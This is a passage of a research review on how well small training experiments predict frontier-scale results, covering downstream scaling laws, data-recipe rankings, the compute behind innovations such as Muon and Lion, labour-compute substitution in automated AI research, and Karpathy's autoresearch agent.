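where *y* is the benchmark score, *L* is the loss on held-out text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. If the formula holds, plotting the score against e^(c × L) gives a straight line, which a developer can extend to a larger model's predicted loss.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this works. They used Gadre and colleagues' published results on 46 benchmark tasks, which came from models of different sizes trained on several datasets, and found a close fit on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, depending on the task, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat before jumping.

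The 39% depends partly on how researchers set up the test. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that also appear in a second set of experiments, and three showed clearly different trends. Scores on a common-sense benchmark rose and fell in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer choices. On a yes-or-no reading benchmark, the second set showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer who wants to forecast a benchmark score therefore has to check the trend in their own setup first.

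Some forecasts work over a useful range. Heineman and colleagues used models with at most a few billion parameters to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prediction error was 1.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and 4.3% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the error was 38.6%. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more near the end of the 13B model's training were generally harder to predict.

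In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seem to be absent in small models and then appear in larger ones, which they called emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of problems it solves goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A score that gives credit for each step would show steady progress. Scoring explains some of the jumps but probably not all. As Lourie, Hu and Cho recount, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that some improvements remain "stubbornly emergent". A researcher who sees only pass-or-fail scores from small models may have no warning of what larger ones will do.

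### Why loss can't choose the training data

Comparing training datasets is harder than comparing architectures because some text is easier to predict than other text. In the first table above, Llama trained on The Pile had a lower loss on held-out text (2.75) than Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu (2.90), but it did considerably worse on the benchmark answers, so choosing the dataset with the lowest loss would have been a mistake.

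Measuring every model on the same held-out text doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which text is chosen. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes code. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups fell on the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measured it on code, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag for a given loss, probably because training on RedPajama lowers loss on code without helping much with everyday passages. On a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, switching the held-out text from C4 to code reversed which training dataset looked better.

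Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments currently have limited ability to predict the results of data research, because neither the loss nor benchmark forecasts are reliable enough.

### Ranking 25 data recipes

Researchers can train small models on each candidate dataset and compare their benchmark scores instead of their loss on ordinary text. The method's reliability depends on decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order for small and large models (guessing gives about 50%).

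The best public test uses DataDecide, a suite of models from 20 million to about 1 billion parameters that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. Heineman and colleagues took seven of the model sizes, from 60 million parameters up, trained on 25 data recipes, and used the smaller models to predict how the recipes would rank at 1 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the 150M models, which take about 1/44 of the compute of the 1B models if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters.

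| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the usual score | With bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73% | 73% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 60% | 62% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68% | 95% |
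| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 46% | 77% |
| Average score over all 30 tasks | 77% | 84% |

Benchmarks usually score a model by accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, while bits per byte, the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length, changes with every small shift in that answer's probability. A 150M model solves almost no maths problems, so the 25 recipes produce nearly the same accuracy and their ranking is mostly chance. But some of the models still give the correct solutions more probability than others. Switching to bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, which partly answers the objection that experiments on models too weak for a task contain "0 signal".

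Heineman and colleagues explain the differences between benchmarks with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models, divided by their average score. The noise is how much a model's score fluctuates over its last few saved versions, also divided by its average. Neither number alone predicts decision accuracy well, but their ratio correlates with it at 0.79. On MATH, a set of competition problems, switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51% to 90%.

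Averaging scores over the last few saved versions of each model, instead of using only the final one, also raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3% for 60M models. Dropping noisy questions helped too. A set of 16 MMLU subjects with high signal-to-noise ratios ranked the recipes better than the full test did, by 2.6 percentage points. Other researchers had found many wrongly marked answers in 20 of MMLU's subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

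### What the rankings leave open

Part of the improvement from bits per byte comes from how decision accuracy is defined. It compares small and large models on the same measure, so the 95% for HellaSwag means that small models predict which recipes give large models a low loss on the correct answers. Developers care more about which recipe will make the large model answer more questions correctly. The two rankings are probably similar but may differ, because accuracy also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong answers.

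The 25 recipes also vary widely in quality, which makes many of the pairs easy to rank. A company choosing between two refined versions of an already good dataset faces a much closer comparison, and the accuracy there could be far below 90%. The 46% on GSM8K isn't proof that small models rank recipes wrongly, because the 1B models are also poor at maths and their own ranking may be mostly noise.

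Very small models can still be useful. With bits per byte, 60M models had a decision accuracy of 94.5% on a set of hard science questions and 92.4% on HellaSwag, using about 280 times less compute than the 1B models. But on the 30-task average their decision accuracy was only 69%, compared with 84% for the 150M models. At the speeds used earlier, one 60M run would take roughly two to four hours on an H100, so ranking all 25 recipes would take one GPU two to four days. An AI agent limited to five-minute runs would have to use much smaller models or much less text. DataDecide includes 20M models, but Heineman and colleagues' comparisons start at 60M.

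Companies choose data this way. Heineman and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 team, which used scaling laws to compare candidate data mixes before the main run. But DataDecide's largest runs stop at about 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and Grok 4 used roughly 800,000 times as much compute. Larger runs are also limited by the amount of data available. A recipe that keeps only the best tenth of a web collection might win every comparison at 1 billion parameters but contain too little text for a run that needs more than 15 trillion tokens. The developer would then have to repeat the text or add lower-quality pages, and the small runs would not have tested either change.

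## How much compute past methods needed, and whether small runs can replace large ones

Frontier models use dozens of methods, and the compute used to discover them is evidence of how small a useful experiment can be. If most of them came from small runs, an agent with one GPU might find new ones in the same way. But if they came from runs close to frontier scale, small experiments would be much less useful, however many the agent could run.

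### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) wanted to know whether legal caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Instead of starting from the most cited papers, he listed 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from the companies' earlier models.

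For each method, he read the paper that introduced it and estimated the total number of operations needed to train every model in the paper. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was. For example, he estimated that training the models in the 2017 transformer paper, including its ablations, took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine with eight GPUs.

The table shows some of his estimates. The last column converts them into time on eight H100s running at 15 to 35% of peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining.

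| Method | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8×10¹⁹ | 2–4 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10¹⁹ | 4–9 hours |
| SwiGLU activation | 2020 | 5.6×10²⁰ | 2–5 days |
| Grouped-query attention (shares memory between parts of the attention step) | 2023 | 1.9×10²¹ | 8–19 days |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1×10²³ | 1–3 years |
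| Multi-head latent attention (compresses what attention has to store) | 2024 | 1.6×10²³ | 2–4 years |
| Multi-token prediction (trains the model to predict several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9×10²³ | 4–10 years |

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, such as splitting a model across many chips. Because the results are mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a model to check that its quality is unchanged. But they do need the chips, and one test of a way to split a model used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s. An agent with a single GPU could not have run that test, even though it involved very little arithmetic.

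Among the other 27 methods, the compute used in the original experiments grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took more than 6×10²² FLOP, compared with one of the seven from before 2020. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median for 2028 to be 10²⁴ FLOP.

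His main finding is that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. In his table, 21 of the methods took less than 2×10²¹ FLOP, which is 1/250,000 of Grok 4's estimated training compute. He adds that a cap might have ruled out fewer methods than his count suggests, because researchers working under it would have economized on compute.

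The finding about eight H100s is weaker than the one about total compute. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the methods, and ten of the 13 others used more than 10²² FLOP. As the table shows, eight H100s would have needed more than a year for the Chinchilla experiments. A researcher could wait that long in principle, but a competitor with more chips would finish first.

### What a list of successes leaves out

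Barnett's list contains only methods that ended up in successful models. If researchers had published 1,000 ideas, each tested with less than 2×10²¹ FLOP, and only 21 had reached Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, the list would look the same. It therefore shows that small experiments can produce important methods, but not how likely a small experiment's result is to hold at scale.

Papers also leave out failed runs and early exploration, so Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The totals are not a lower bound on the compute needed, because researchers could have used less. For the methods that took the least compute, the omissions hardly matter. If the transformer had followed nine failed projects, each using as much compute as the transformer itself, the total would be 4×10²⁰ FLOP, about the same as one of Zhao and colleagues' 3B runs.

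The compute needed to validate a method matters more. Barnett mostly counts the first paper on a method, and he acknowledges that showing it still works at scale may take much more compute. The two cases on his list where a company tested an outside idea before adopting it are both from DeepSeek, which took up fill-in-the-middle training, where a model learns to complete a gap in a text, and multi-token prediction. The original fill-in-the-middle experiments took 6.6×10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's took 8.6×10²². For multi-token prediction, the original experiments took 3.9×10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek's took 1.7×10²³. So DeepSeek, which is known for making do with fewer chips, still used roughly as much compute to test these methods as their inventors had.

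### Muon: from speed contests to a trillion parameters

The optimizer Muon shows what can happen between discovering a method with little compute and using it in a very large run. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, in contests to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

Muon treats the weights of a hidden layer as one matrix, whereas Adam adjusts each weight separately. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, which a few strong directions usually dominate. It orthogonalizes this average so that every direction gets an update of the same strength. The layer therefore learns faster in directions that Adam would barely update.

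By early 2025, Muon had done well in small models, but nobody had shown that it worked in large ones. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI and UCLA identified two changes Muon needed.

One was weight decay. *AdaMuon* (2025) explains that without it, the weights can grow too large for bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training. This format keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding wipes out small updates more easily as a weight grows.

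The other was a correction to the size of the updates. After orthogonalization, the entries of an *m* × *n* matrix have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n). That is 0.06 for a square matrix of width 256 but only 0.016 for one of width 4,096, so the same learning rate would move a wide model's weights a quarter as far. Muon also works only on matrices. Adam still has to update the remaining weights, and its steps have a different size, so developers would have had to tune two learning rates. Liu and colleagues fixed both problems with a single factor:

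W_new = W − r × (0.2 × √max(m, n) × O + λ × W)

Here O is the orthogonalized update, *r* is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape, and the factor of 0.2 makes the update about as large as Adam's.

Liu and colleagues reported that, with these changes, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss and worked in large runs without further tuning. Moonshot AI used it to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²³ FLOP. For Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, the company added a third change, the limit on the size of queries and keys, before its spike-free run.

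Muon also had an engineering problem that a small contest could not have revealed. An early estimate was that Muon would add 0.5% to the computation of a training run like Llama 3 405B's. *Dion* (2025) objects that this estimate assumes no chip repeats another chip's work. Moonshot's published implementation repeats work across chips, so at that size the optimizer's computation would delay training.

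*Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck. The software libraries of the time happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, which later versions no longer do. Kimi K2's design also splits most of the model into small experts, whose matrices are quick to orthogonalize, and Moonshot's way of dividing work between chips happened to spread this computation evenly. Both papers propose alternatives to Muon, so they have some reason to emphasize its difficulties. But if they are right, Muon could have been too slow in a model of the same size with a different design.

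Other labs have since adopted Muon. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's version with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) notes that Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a controlled comparison, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models with 3 and 8 billion active parameters, and that its lead grew with the batch size, though one type of layer did better with AdamW. The largest of these runs took about 5×10²² FLOP, 1/10,000 of Grok 4's compute.

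The small contests therefore correctly showed that Muon helps, but they did not provide the settings, the protection against oversized weights, or an implementation that runs efficiently on thousands of chips. Liu and colleagues could calculate the update correction from the matrix's shape alone, without a large run. Weight growth is harder to predict that way because it depends on how long the model trains.

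Later attempts to improve Muon show how unreliable small gains can be. *Tune the Baseline First* re-tested a variant that changes the strength of weight decay during training, which its inventor had reported to beat constant decay. It trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters and tuned the learning rate and decay for both methods. After tuning, about 10% of the variant's advantage remained at the smallest size, 13% at the middle size and 21% at the largest, and the gain was consistent across seeds. An untuned comparison at the smallest size would have overstated the variant's benefit, but a researcher who ran only the tuned comparison at that size might have dismissed an improvement that grows with scale. Three sizes this small are too few to show how far the growth continues.

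### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute rests mainly on a review of published models. His team followed successive generations of OpenAI's GPT models, BERT and its variants, Llama and DeepSeek's models, assuming that each family's training data changed little between generations. They classified a method as compute-dependent if it appeared only in the largest models, and as compute-independent if it also appeared in small ones.

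A method can also be missing from small models for other reasons. Multi-query attention saves memory, and the developers of a small model may have had enough memory without it. Some methods in large models solve problems that only large models have, but that doesn't mean nobody could have studied those problems in smaller experiments.

Josephson's best example is DeepSeek-V3. Its final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s. Josephson credits the difference to multi-head latent attention, a mixture-of-experts design and training with lower-precision numbers. He says the most important of these methods work best at scale. But a company with relatively few chips developed or refined them, which is some evidence against the idea that researchers need frontier compute to find such methods.

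Barnett estimates that the experiments behind DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, took 1.2×10²³ FLOP, and those behind multi-head latent attention took 1.6×10²³. At the speeds used above, DeepSeek-V3's final run took between 1.5×10²⁴ and 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, so each set of experiments used about 3 to 10% of that. These experiments were much larger than five-minute runs but smaller than full-sized ones, and look more like the "mid-scale" experiments that Josephson thinks are enough.

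A shortage of chips may even have helped. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* argues that companies with little compute have reason to try risky ideas that could greatly reduce how much they need, whereas a company with the largest runs loses more if an unproven idea fails. But the larger company can run more tests of whether an idea scales.

Greenblatt replied that researchers developed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which roughly agrees with Barnett's figure for all the experiments in the transformer paper. Greenblatt equates this to one hour on an H100, but it would take almost three hours even at peak speed, and 8 to 19 hours is more realistic. In his comment on Josephson's post, he guesses that the inventors first noticed each effect with 5 to 100 times less compute and used the larger runs to confirm it. He doubts that those larger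 runs were essential.

But he also concedes that the versions in current models probably came from larger experiments. Barnett's list allows a rough comparison between original methods and their later versions:

| Original method | FLOP | Later version | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 9.6×10¹⁹ | Changed for longer texts | 1.0×10²² |
| Multi-query attention | About 10¹⁹ (Greenblatt) | Grouped-query attention | 1.9×10²¹ |
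| Mixture-of-experts | About 10¹⁹ (Greenblatt) | DeepSeekMoE | 1.2×10²³ |

The later versions took about 100 to 12,000 times as much compute. The ratios in the last two rows are probably too high, because Greenblatt counted the papers' largest runs and Barnett counted all their experiments. Researchers also tend to use whatever compute they have, so these figures do not show how much the later versions required. Greenblatt thinks that careful scaling analysis of small experiments might have found the later versions, and that it is unclear how much the refinements added. Nobody has tested either claim. Still, if a company has to refine its ideas as DeepSeek did, it would need most of the experimental compute even after a one-GPU agent gave it a very good idea.

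Another participant in the thread drew a different conclusion from Josephson's result. If most breakthroughs bring larger gains at larger scales, the past pace of progress may have depended on steadily growing compute. A company whose compute stopped growing would then reach diminishing returns much sooner.

### Can research labour replace compute?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies raise their compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

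Suppose that compute and labour matter equally at the start, and AI systems then multiply a company's research labour by 1,000 while its compute stays the same. Under the standard formula for combining two inputs, its research effort would grow as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 0.89 | 16× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the wages, headcount, compute prices and training compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its two models of what researchers need gave opposite answers.

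The baseline model treats compute as a number of operations, regardless of how large the experiments are. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period, and companies increased their compute per employee even faster than the relative price changed. This gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.

In the other model, researchers need experiments close to frontier scale. The number a company can run is

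E = x × (research compute) / (compute of its frontier training runs)

where *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousand times smaller than the largest, *x* is 1,000. Each operation became cheaper, but frontier runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In this model, σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

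Whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips depends partly on σ. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu consider this plausible, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it could happen only if each advance made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would already have produced an explosion of progress. Whitfill and Wu think that is unlikely.

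The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, but the second model is supposed to measure how companies trade labour for experiments. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

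Later evidence also contradicts the assumed ratio. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If so, the rest of that work used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, not a third as much. The error would cancel out in the estimation if it were constant, but not if the ratio changed over the decade.

The baseline result also depends on the method for pricing compute. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated that price, the baseline σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. A σ slightly below 1 would make labour and compute weak complements, and it reduces the growth in research effort in the table above from 330× to 16×.

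Barnett's trend suggests that the truth lies between the models, because compute for experiments grew more slowly than compute for the largest runs. Frontier training compute has grown by 4 to 5× a year, while the compute used in papers that introduced new methods grew by 2.5× a year. The trend is only weak evidence against the second model, because it leaves out most of the validation that companies do in private. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that nobody knows whether experiments must grow in step with frontier runs.

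Whitfill and Wu hold *x* fixed, so it doesn't affect their results. But *x* depends on how well findings transfer from small runs, and AI agents might improve that transfer. If people could extrapolate reliably only from runs a hundred times smaller than the frontier, and an agent learned to do it from runs a thousand times smaller, a company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Labour would then be replacing compute, even in the model that seems to rule this out.

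One commenter under Josephson's post guessed that cutting compute fivefold, with the same human researchers, would make algorithmic progress about 2× slower. With fully automated research, he guessed 3.5×, because AI researchers also run on chips, so the cut would reduce both the experiments and the number of researchers. He assumed that the elasticity is 1 and that progress depends on the square root of compute, but didn't test either assumption.

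Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest better tests in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

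### An AI improving itself on fixed compute

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, also ask what happens if better algorithms help mainly in large runs. Researchers usually assume that a model's capabilities, C, depend on the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

C = A × T

Doubling either doubles C. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues have shown that this formula is wrong, and offer an extreme alternative:

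C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000 under both formulas. Raising A to 1,000 gives 100,000 under the usual formula but still 10,000 under the alternative. Once A reaches T, an AI system that discovered better algorithms would gain nothing from them until someone built more chips.

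They also use the usual formula to estimate how close AI research is to speeding itself up without extra inputs. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and estimate that a one-point rise takes about 15% more effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). By their estimate, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or each round of improvement will be slower than the last.

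Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 9% for the period since early 2025. They base this on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive, spread over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return is increasing.

If progress is biased towards large runs, an AI system that cannot add compute needs larger gains in research productivity. For example, if the same research effort produced half as much algorithmic progress with fixed compute, each one-point improvement would have to raise research productivity by about 30% instead of 15%.

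But Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why progress could look biased towards larger runs even if it doesn't have to be. Companies expected their training runs to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would work well in larger runs and had little reason to look for ones that make better use of a fixed amount of compute. They also couldn't have tested methods that need far more compute than they had. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for progress that follows researchers' incentives. If an AI system had to improve itself on fixed compute, it might focus its research on getting more out of runs of that size, as academic groups already do to some extent.

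Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress for small runs than at frontier scale (about 1.5× a year compared with 2.5×, by Cunningham and colleagues' reading). Small runs could probably improve faster than this, since most of the research behind their progress was aimed at larger models. The Muon optimizer came from people who were trying to speed up small runs, and it was later used to train models with trillions of parameters.

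Fixed compute would also make the transfer problem easier. An AI system working inside a company with Grok 4's compute would need methods that work at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, but not at a hundred times that. It could run some tests near that size, and its small experiments would have to predict results only up to a scale the company had already reached. A system that could use only one GPU couldn't run those tests, and would have to rely on someone else to find out which of its ideas work at larger scale.

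## What AI research agents have learned from small experiments

Automated systems were searching for better training methods in small experiments before language models could do research. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google, describe one such search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They wrote each optimizer as a short program and started the search from AdamW. At each step, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one and changed a line of the copy. It scored the new program by training a small model with it, which took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. Each search scored 20,000 to 30,000 programs, and the whole project took about 3,000 chip-days.

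Chen and colleagues searched for a new optimizer by testing programs on small tasks, but the models meant to use it could take more than 10,000 times as much compute. They found that searches often reached a point after which the programs kept improving on the small tasks but got worse on larger ones. On a task about 500 times larger than the small ones, results began to decline after 15% of one search and after 90% of another. Half of 50 searches reached this point early, and the ones that reached it later tended to find programs that worked better on larger tasks.

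They therefore put the promising programs through a filter. A program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the small one before they tried it on a task a hundred times larger. This is a short scaling ladder, and its top rung was still at least a hundred times below the largest intended uses. They also simplified the winning program by hand, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that the search had added and that made no difference. The result was Lion, which changes each weight by

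−r × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

where *r* is the learning rate, *g* is the current gradient and *m* is a running average of past gradients. (Weight decay is left out here.) Every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion stores one extra number per weight where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory.

### Did Lion hold up in larger models?

Lion's advantage in language models seemed to grow with model size in small experiments, but larger experiments showed little advantage. On two small datasets, Lion trained a 336-million-parameter model 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as AdamW, and on one of them it trained a 731-million-parameter model twice as fast. Chen and colleagues then trained models with 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger dataset. They saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. Lion's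 models scored slightly higher on language-understanding benchmarks, but the lead shrank from 0.7 points at 1.1 billion parameters to 0.4 at 7.5 billion.

Model size may not explain why the speed-up disappeared, because the dataset changed too. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimizers differ less when training data is plentiful and high-quality. Still, an agent that extrapolated from the two smaller models would have predicted a speed-up of more than 2× at 7.5 billion parameters.

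Other researchers have also found little advantage for Lion. According to *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), a 2023 test on BERT and T5 found Lion and AdamW about equal, with AdamW ahead on a few tasks, and a 2025 test on models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters found little difference. *Adam-mini* (2024), which introduces a rival optimizer, reports failing to get Lion to work well at 20 million or 125 million parameters, even with tuning advice other researchers had developed on models with 150 million parameters or more.

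The most careful test came from Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned eleven optimizers separately on models with 130 to 520 million parameters. Lion was at most 5% slower than a well-tuned AdamW and sometimes faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as model size increased. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same setting would have been unfair to one of them.

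The filter seems to have worked, in that Lion trains language models far larger than its search tasks about as well as the usual optimizers while using less memory. The speed-up seen in small models did not hold at larger scale. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 review, concludes that in general, transfer depends on whether the search tasks resemble the target in scale, gradient statistics and hardware limits. Nobody can fully check this without training at the target size.

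### Karpathy's autoresearch

Lion's search changed programs at random and learned only from their scores. A language-model agent can also use what people have published about larger models. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called this little more than AutoML, the automated search that AI companies had used for years. AutoML systems mostly depend on random variation or evolution and don't read papers. Karpathy replied to the critics that some of the older methods were not nearly as powerful.

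Karpathy ran an AI research agent on nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models. Over about two days, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), it tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and kept about 20 that lowered the loss. The gains added up, and the changes also worked in a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

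The two models differ in size by more than their layer counts, because nanochat also sets the width from the number of layers. If width grows in proportion to depth, the 24-layer model has about eight times as many parameters as the smaller one, and it takes about 64 times as much compute if the training text grows in step. Both are still tiny compared with Grok 4. The 1.80-hour run uses eight GPUs, or about 14 GPU-hours, and Grok 4 took about 17 million times as many.

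Cutting the time by 11% is a speed-up of 1.12×, or about 0.6% on average for each of the 20 changes. Because results vary between seeds, a single short run can't reliably detect so small a gain, and an agent that tries 700 changes will keep some by luck. A lucky score can also lead the agent to reject good changes, because the next change has to beat that score and a real gain of 0.6% may not be enough. The time of 1.80 hours shows that the changes helped as a group at 24 layers, but not that each one did, and a few of them may account for most of the gain.

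### Why the changes carried over

Part of the reason is probably how Karpathy built nanochat. The user chooses the number of layers, and the code calculates the width, learning rates, weight decay and training length from that number. An agent that improves the 12-layer model is therefore mostly adjusting the constants in rules that already account for size. The nanochat leaderboard also requires a change to work at different depths, not just the one being timed. Karpathy argued in a January 2026 post, reproduced in CFA UK's *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), that developers should optimize a whole family of models controlled by one setting, because this gives them confidence before they pay for "the big run".

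Some of the changes also fixed omissions in the code. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and missing regularization on one set of embeddings. If these were oversights, fixing them is likely to help at many model sizes, although the best regularization strength may change.

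Other lessons are tied to the short run. Garry's List reproduced a chart from a separate autoresearch session, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. Several of them would need another test before anyone used them in a long run:

| Change the agent kept | Why it might not hold in a longer run |
|---|---|
| Halved the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000 | A smaller batch allows more steps in a fixed time, but the best batch size grows with the amount of training text |
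| Added a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 5% of the run | 5% of a five-minute run is only 15 seconds, and a long run may need a different share |
| Lowered the learning rate over the last 70% of the run instead of the last 50% | The best schedule changes with the length of the run |
| Limited more layers to nearby text, in the end only 256 tokens | Shorter attention saves time, but the loss may not reveal a weakness on long documents |

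An agent judged by the loss after five minutes of training has good reason to make all four changes, because it is looking for the best model that one machine can train in that time. That is a different problem from finding the best way to train a large model.

In Karpathy's next round, the agent changed the architecture as well as the settings. He had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model as quickly as possible. In achierius and karpathy (2026), an exchange on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that the round had cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He gave no results for a model larger than the one on the leaderboard.

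Karpathy has proposed that groups of agents should tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger ones. This is a scaling ladder, and his published results cover only its smallest models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, classes the nanochat speed-ups as anecdotal evidence about how much agents accelerate AI research. It is more interested in public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where researchers can compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. Such a comparison would show how good agents are at improving small models, but researchers would still have to test the improvements at scale.

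### From a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic has taken an idea that AI agents found using a small model and tested it on a commercial one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The agents' weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and their strong one had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

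They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

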